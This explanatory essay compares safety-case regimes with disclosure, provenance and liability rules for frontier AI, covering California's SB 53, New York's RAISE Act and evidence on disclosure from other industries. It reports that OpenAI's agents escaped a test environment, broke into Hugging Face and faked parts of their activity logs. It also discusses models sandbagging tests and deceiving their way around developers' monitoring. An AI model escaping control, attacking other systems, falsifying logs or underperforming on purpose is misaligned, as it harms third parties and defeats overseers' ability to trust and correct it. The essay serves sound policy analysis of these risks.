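# Alternatives to safety-case regimes for AI developers: disclosure, data provenance and liability rules

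## What a safety-case regime asks of AI developers, and what is proposed instead

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and laws usually identify them by how much computation they use in training. Governments worry that people could use these models to carry out large cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that the models might act on their own in ways nobody wanted. Under a safety-case regime, one of the stricter proposals, a developer must satisfy a reviewer, with argument and evidence, that a system is safe enough before training, using or releasing it. Other proposals would require less in advance. A developer might have to publish information about its models, show where its training data came from, or pay for harm once it has happened.

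### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a safety claim (the "objective"), the arguments for that claim, the evidence supporting those arguments, and the scope within which all of it holds.

They sketch an example for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. The claim is that the chatbot has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The argument is that it couldn't cause such an event even if it tried, because it falls short of the abilities needed, called "red lines". As evidence, the developer submits its test results, a record of how experts chose the red lines, a report from outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous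 behaviour, and a forecast of how much more capable the chatbot could become after release. The scope includes a margin for a year of such improvement. Once the chatbot exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

Nobody could confirm a number like that by observation. It would take about thirty million years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below one in ten million, according to a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the rate). The safety case therefore depends nearly entirely on the argument that the experts drew the red lines in the right places and that the tests would catch a model that had crossed one. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch would be good enough for a real system.

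In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its test results are enough to show that a model is safe. The results alone don't make a safety case, and neither does a checklist of good practices. Many frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for spotting and reducing risk. A framework might commit the company to extra safeguards once a model gains some dangerous ability. In a safety case, the company would also have to justify that threshold and explain why a particular model below it is safe to release.

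The chatbot example uses the easiest kind of argument, that the model is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. This is the first of four categories of argument that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety Cases*. If a model is too capable for that argument, the developer can argue that control measures would stop it from doing damage, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do damage. For much more powerful systems, they consider relying on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. The inability argument gets weaker with each generation of models, and the others are much harder to make.

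In a safety-case regime, a developer needs permission to release a model, and that permission depends on its safety case. Without this requirement, a company could file the same document and release the model regardless. The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for holes in it, and someone with the power to refuse makes the decision. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. People who like safety cases as a discipline for engineers may still doubt that a government office should approve models based on them.

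### Where the idea came from

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction there to 1965. In other dangerous industries, companies mostly had to follow fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount how a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made that approach look weak, because a company could follow the rules without thinking through how its own plant might fail.

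One of those accidents was the explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Under 1992 regulations, an operator could not run an installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

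Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases have made these industries safer, partly because serious accidents are rare. Practitioners mostly think that safety cases work.

### Where AI stood at the end of 2026

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By 18 November it had gone further, reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The practice is voluntary, as no law requires OpenAI to continue it, and OpenAI both writes the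 cases and decides what follows from them.

The European Union comes closer to requiring a safety case by law. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it puts the model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. In the report, the company must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, state the safety margin, and describe the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

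That is a safety case in most respects, though it isn't called one. But signing is voluntary, since a company can try to show compliance another way, and a signatory doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. The European Commission can demand more information, fine the company and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model, but it would mostly do so after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one company's plan for meeting both the EU's and California's duties. It covers models that OpenAI has released but only some of the risks from models used inside the company.

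American practice is harder to describe because the rules are secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" for sharing frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The order doesn't require developers to get a licence, and a writer for the legal site Just Security argued that it couldn't lawfully have done so without authority from Congress.

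Officials had meanwhile used export controls to block Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable, and then pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the administration had approved, the business news site PYMNTS reported. Anthropic's models became available again on 1 July. The title of an Axios newsletter from that June, *Trump's shadow AI policy*, is a fair description of this way of governing. CNBC later reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were choosing who gets the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter. But a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

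The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers the framework voluntary in name only. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain information about it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, also calls the result de facto licensing, and notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who has been able to read it. So the United States has some kind of check on model releases, but not a safety-case regime, and the public can't tell what, if anything, a developer had to show to pass it.

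As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to legally require frontier developers to get a safety case accepted before they train or release a model. The EU's model report comes closest. China has required companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before launching many public chatbots, but the assessment mostly covers the content the chatbots produce. OpenAI now wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements that depend on what a model can do, which could include safety cases but wouldn't have to.

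### Objections to safety cases

The science may be too young to support safety cases. According to another analysis at Just Security, a drug regulator can test a compound with a known formula, but an AI model's behaviour depends on later training, how people use it and what other software it connects to. Experts also disagree about the tests. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous future systems.

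Supporters can answer that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, which shouldn't release a model if it can't explain why the model is safe. That seems right for a model with obviously dangerous abilities, but less satisfying for one that is probably safe when nobody can prove it. A regulator would then have to either block a useful model or accept a weak argument, and after a few years it might well get used to accepting weak arguments.

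Safety cases may also be poorly suited to dealing with adversaries. Safety engineers mostly deal with things that break, such as valves and engines, whereas attackers look for gaps in the safety case. A model might also behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases apart, and that attempts to apply the method to security have run into practical difficulties. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have sketched a case built on control, in which the developer assumes that the model may work against its safeguards and tries to show that they would hold. This answers the objection in principle, but such cases don't have a long record of holding up, unlike those for oil platforms, which more or less do.

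Someone then has to judge the safety case, and governments may not have the staff to do it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in the PYMNTS report that the Trump administration had done "no hiring of experts" and was running an "almost vibes-based system". The usual reply is that the developer does most of the work in a safety case and outside specialists can help review it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes one version of this outside help, in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. OpenAI has also backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors.

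An assessor that depends on the company for access is in a weaker position than a regulator with a legal right to it, so outside help can only partly make up for a government's lack of expertise. Still, lack of expertise is an odd reason for American officials to do without safety cases when they are already deciding who gets which model. A safety case would at least give them a written argument to consider.

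The last objection, which comes partly from safety engineers, is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this point for years. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had failed to catch the dangers in its design, a kind of failure engineers call "paper safety".

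The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a related complaint about AI safety cases. He says that they have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, provided that the work starts when design does and continues until the system is retired. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because the test flights succeeded. They think that most work on AI safety cases has missed this, because it concentrates on a justification written after training.

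Clymer and colleagues suggest a different remedy: reviewing an opposing "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Starting early looks like the better fix, but it is demanding, and a reviewer who sees only the finished document will have trouble telling whether the developer did so.

### Disclosure, provenance and liability

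A disclosure rule legally requires developers to publish or report information, but not to win approval. Its supporters hope that others will act on what they learn. A regulator might open an investigation, for example, or a customer might go elsewhere. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Such rules need less settled science than a safety-case regime, because nobody has to decide that a model is safe. But a company can publish a poor plan and still comply. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new laws increasingly build companies' own frameworks into reporting duties, and they assess twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria to find out what the companies have committed to. Incident reports have a similar problem when companies choose what to report. Mackenzie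 Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants mandatory reporting together with the power to investigate.

Training-data provenance is the record of where a model's training data came from and how the developer obtained and processed it. A law might require a public summary, or a detailed file that only a regulator sees. Writers and artists want such records to find out whether a company used their work. The safety argument is less direct. A model picks up knowledge and habits from its data, so an inspector who knew what was in the data might know better what to test for, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. How much anyone could predict about a model from the record is an empirical question.

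Liability makes a company pay for harm. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and patients die. Under negligence, the families would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they would only have to show that the developer caused the harm, however careful it had been. The model ARCH Act, a draft bill, would apply strict liability to catastrophes. Product liability covers harm from a defect in a company's product, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. If the developer and another company running the agent were both responsible, joint and several liability would let the families collect the whole sum from either one, which could then try to recover a share from the other.

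Liability applies after harm happens (ex post), whereas safety cases and most disclosure duties apply before (ex ante). A company that expects to pay damages may take more care beforehand, and much of the case for liability rests on that. But some harms would exceed what any company could pay, so the threat of damages doesn't fully deter them. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and the developer could pay at most $10 billion. A precaution that cuts the chance of the disaster by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society (1% of $100 billion), but it saves the developer only $100 million in expected damages. If the precaution costs $300 million, a developer that considers only its own money will skip it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court could award.

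Safe harbours and preemption also come up when lawmakers negotiate these rules. A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In the United States, it could override state rules like California's even if Congress did not replace them with anything of similar strength.

### Five questions to ask of any rule

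The rules differ in so many details that it's easy to lose track of what each would do for the public. These questions help, and it's useful to apply them first to a safety-case regime.

1. Does the rule act before harm happens? A safety-case regime does. It can stop a release, which a lawsuit brought after a disaster obviously can't.

2. Whose information does it rest on? In a safety case nearly all of it comes from the developer, which knows most about the model and also has most to gain from a favourable decision.

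3. Who can check that information? A reviewer with only a document can find bad reasoning, but needs access to the model to find a bad test. Under some rules the checking falls to journalists or to a court, possibly years later.

4. What happens on failure? If a reviewer rejects a safety case, the developer has to wait or change the system. Failure under a disclosure rule might mean a fine, and the model could stay on sale throughout.

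5. Who bears the cost? The developer pays to write a safety case, and taxpayers probably pay for much of the review. Users pay too if a good model reaches them late. If the reviewer accepts a bad case, the cost falls on the people the system harms, unless liability law moves it back to the developer.

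## California's SB 53: publishing safety plans and reporting incidents

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report some serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. No official has to approve a plan or a model under SB 53, so its first year gives some idea of what disclosure can do on its own.

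SB 53 followed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. His veto statement called for an approach based on evidence about how AI was developing (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). A working group of experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies are meant to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they have most of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims.

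### What the law requires

The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model but had little revenue wouldn't need a safety plan.

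The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time would not meet the definition.

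A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models used only inside the company. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards. According to a California Assembly analysis from July 2025, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

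By the time it releases a new model, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that companies often publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must keep the full version for five years and, where it can do so safely, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

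Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries, which the public doesn't see, are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

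- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

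A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they can't obtain the companies' reports through a public records request. From 2027, Cal OES must give the governor and the legislature a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

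SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a protected employee who warns the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same without the warning.

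These protections cover only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce the disclosure duties, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A company commits a violation if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would apparently not face this fine. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. According to Stelling and colleagues,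 it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

### SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 1047 would have required more than SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that frontier companies would have had to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, maintain a kill switch, and undergo annual outside audits. LegiPlex's bill digest says the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted audit report. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also lists a ban on some deployments and a dedicated regulatory board among the provisions that SB 53 lacks.

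Even this fell short of a safety-case regime, because the developer would have judged for itself whether a model was safe enough to release. But an auditor would have checked inside the company each year whether it was doing what it had promised, which SB 53 doesn't require.

SB 53 lost some of its strength during 2025 before it became law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update key definitions by regulation, whereas the final law has a state department send recommendations to the legislature. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited incident reports mostly to cases of actual harm, according to a later California Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech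 industry. However, one change strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for the risks it covers from more than 100 deaths in the July version to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law.

As amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act caps penalties at $1 million per violation and that enforcement starts in January 2027.

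New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could matter. New York will give companies only 72 hours to report an incident, according to a comparison of the two laws in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). It is also creating an office with the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk adds that the office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services and will enforce parts of the Act itself. The office may matter more than the deadline because it could make a vague duty more specific without a new law.

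### What the public would learn about one release

Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue is about to release a model called Heron. Under the company's framework, a model counts as dangerous if it scores above 60% on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. Heron scores 52%, so the company plans to release it with its ordinary safeguards.

Under SB 53, anyone could read the framework and a summary of the test and its result, apart from any redactions. They could also learn that an outside firm helped with the testing, though perhaps not that it had only five days. A biologist who thought the 60% threshold was far too high could object publicly. None of this would delay the release, because the company can publish its report the same day.

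With a safety case, the company would have to start with a claim, perhaps that for the next year Heron can't meaningfully help someone trying to make a dangerous virus. It would then have to explain why a model scoring up to 60% is harmless and why five days were enough to draw out the model's full ability. It would also have to rule out that Heron had deliberately underperformed, and show that an eight-point margin allows for users finding better ways to work with it. If the reviewer found any of these arguments unconvincing, the company would have to delay Heron.

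Now suppose that Heron had scored 63%. SB 53 helps here, because the company would have to apply whatever extra safeguards its framework promises. But as the law is written, the company could also change the framework without anyone's agreement. It could raise the threshold to 70%, release Heron, and publish the new framework and a justification up to 30 days after the change. It couldn't lie about what it had done, and the justification might be embarrassing.

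### What happened in the first year

Developers already had most of the paperwork that SB 53 requires. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and several routinely released system cards. Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and listed the changes between four versions of it from December 2025 to July 2026. But Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that outsiders can't check the list because Anthropic withdrew the three earlier versions.

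The first alleged violation came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop a model with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that the company didn't appear to have put them in place.

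OpenAI denied violating SB 53, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do that, although it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

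Outsiders were able to make a specific accusation within days of the release only because OpenAI had published both its promise and its *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card. The dispute also shows how the burden of proof differs between the two regimes. A safety-case regime would have required OpenAI to convince a reviewer beforehand that the model couldn't work alone for long, whereas under SB 53 it could go ahead on its own reading, and the Attorney General would have to convince a court that the reading was wrong. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public.

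Incident reporting has gone worse. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins of their own. None of these triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, but in this incident the models escaped their developer's control and attacked another company.

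Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* how the definition could miss such a case. California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories, and three of the categories require actual harm on a scale that this incident didn't reach. The fourth is deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company, and that it would be even harder to show that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

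Later evidence that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs makes it easier to argue that they used deception, but the second condition, that the incident reveal a greater risk of catastrophe, remains. This condition is strange for a reporting duty because the state would need to know a lot about an incident to decide whether it meets the condition, and the state is supposed to get that information from the report. The company makes the first decision about whether an incident qualifies.

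Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first yearly summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027, so the public can't yet tell whether companies have sent any.

### How much the published documents contain

Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve companies' frameworks against criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. No company scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and companies often used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure them. Most also avoided firm commitments on major decisions, promising only that they "may consider" a pause in development, for example.

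The low scores are hard to blame entirely on immature science, because the researchers found that a company copying its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But a young industry was always going to do badly by the standards of nuclear power, and the researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. They also finished their work before SB 53 took effect.

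The frameworks also differ in the measures they include. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some include deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others go no further than pausing development. A company can comply with SB 53 with either kind of plan.

A broader measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Some of the drop probably comes from changes to the questions and the companies covered. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, which the researchers take as a sign that big developers want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The index came out in December 2025, so it is a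 baseline for judging the law and can't show its effects.

Zhu examined what happens when companies change their frameworks, which matters more now that breaking one can lead to a fine. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and checked whether the company's own account of each revision would tell a reader about each significant change. On a strict standard, 64% of the changes were "silent". Companies didn't mention about 30% of the changes at all, and mentioned another 34% without making clear what had changed or in which direction. Three-quarters of the commitments that changed became weaker or disappeared. Companies were silent about 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

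An AI model did much of the coding for this study and no second person independently checked it, although repeated runs mostly agreed. Some of the revisions predate SB 53, so they don't show companies breaking it. But the law wouldn't have prevented most of these omissions, because it requires a company to justify a new version but not to list what changed. A company could sincerely explain that it was adapting to new evidence and not mention that it had dropped a test. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list their changes. Anthropic's marked-up copy of one revision showed all five of the significant changes he found. This would be an easy amendment, and it's hard to think of a good argument against it.

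### Whether disclosure is enough

The best thing about SB 53 is that it needs less settled science than a safety-case regime and doesn't require California to employ experts who could overrule a company's engineers. Complying probably costs little, because large developers were already writing most of these documents and the law leaves smaller ones out of its heaviest duties. If regulators don't yet know what a good safety case looks like, it makes sense to begin by collecting information. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law on these grounds. They argue that acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed, so they want a law that produces evidence for better rules.

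Critics reply that the law is cheap to comply with because it requires so little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described its minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom admitting that the bill "does a little, not enough".

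Supporters can answer that the law makes a company's safety promises enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment. Now it risks a lawsuit, and employees who speak up have some protection. This is a real gain, but unless other incentives counter it, the law also encourages vague plans, because the Attorney General can much more easily enforce a promise to pause at a precise score than a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

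Publicity is supposed to counteract this, since customers, journalists and researchers can compare the plans. That works for a group like the Midas Project, whose job includes reading these documents. I doubt many customers read them, and the pattern in the transparency index is consistent with companies seeing little benefit in standing out.

The law did a poor job of collecting evidence in 2026. The most important facts about the summer's incidents came from companies that chose to reveal them, and OpenAI limited what its outside investigators could examine. Supporters of the approach can fairly call this a drafting mistake that lawmakers can correct without giving up on disclosure. Arnold and Llerena would extend reporting to loss of control and security failures even when nobody gets hurt. They also want a minimum standard for risk assessments. A company must currently send the state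 a summary of any assessment it makes of internal risks, which gives it a reason to make fewer of them.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and Calvin thinks mandatory audits and stronger duties could have helped prevent such incidents. They may be right, but both supported the bill, and nobody can know what an auditor visiting once a year would have noticed. A better argument for audits is that someone other than the company should check whether it keeps its promises.

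OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wants it to be stronger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked the state in August to require tighter security and monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford them, but said they might be necessary anyway. The $500 million threshold removes much of this concern for now, although the concern would return if California extended the rules to smaller companies.

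CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He had also recently signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the OpenAI-backed bills on independent assessment and AI auditors.

The state's recommendations followed on 18 November, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They call for California, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards, require independent testing from training through release, widen incident reporting, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals, and federal preemption could block them even if they pass. If they took effect, they would fill most of the gaps that critics found in SB 53 and require developers to do much of the work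 that a safety case involves.

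## What mandatory disclosure did in other industries

SB 53 is too new to show whether publishing safety information makes AI companies safer, but governments have required disclosure in other industries for decades, and economists have studied the effects. Three of the best-known cases are restaurant hygiene grades, an inventory of toxic chemicals, and report cards for heart surgeons. The results are less encouraging than disclosure's popularity would suggest.

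### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years, but diners hadn't seen the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display in their windows a grade from their latest health inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, and a score in the 80s earned a B.

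Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%, but that could have happened because inspectors graded more leniently. Scores clustered suspiciously at 90, the lowest score that earned an A.

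Jin and Leslie therefore turned to hospital records, which inspectors couldn't influence. They compared admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison. In 1998 foodborne admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. In their full analysis, they estimated that the cards reduced foodborne admissions by about 20%.

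Nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grades since Jin and Leslie published their study in 2003. Officials and commentators cited the study's illness finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Ho and colleagues had believed the finding too, but while designing a randomised trial of grades for Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They wondered why the result in Los Angeles had been so clear, so they extended the hospital data from five years to 26.

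The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994 and 1995, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Infections were already falling when grading began. In Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, about twice the fall in Los Angeles. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of restaurant grading.

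Ho and colleagues reran the original analysis on the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, yet the analysis found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles with these counties and let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends, the effect disappeared.

In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but agreed that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones, and a rule from 1998 can't explain a decline that began well before it.

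Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, and nobody has overturned them. Diners seem to react to hygiene information when they see it at the right time. In San Francisco, *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to better ones. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that got one warning became less likely to get another. It is harder to establish whether fewer people fall ill. The results in New York City were more encouraging than those in Los Angeles, because salmonella infections fell faster in New York City than in the rest of the state after grading began.

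### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986 Congress required many American manufacturers to report each year how much of each listed chemical every factory released into the air, water or land. Most of these releases were legal, and the law didn't require anyone to reduce them. According to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and most environmental groups took little interest at first. A congressman had estimated in 1985 that 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals went into the air each year, and industry had dismissed this as paranoia. The companies' first reports added up to 2.7 billion pounds.

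Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. Many people credit the inventory with this, but Graham and Miller point out that the Clean Air Act of 1990 also brought in new controls on toxic emissions, and that changes at a few plants could shift the national figures. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the total reduction in releases to surface water. One had closed, one was producing less because of weak demand, and one had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA.

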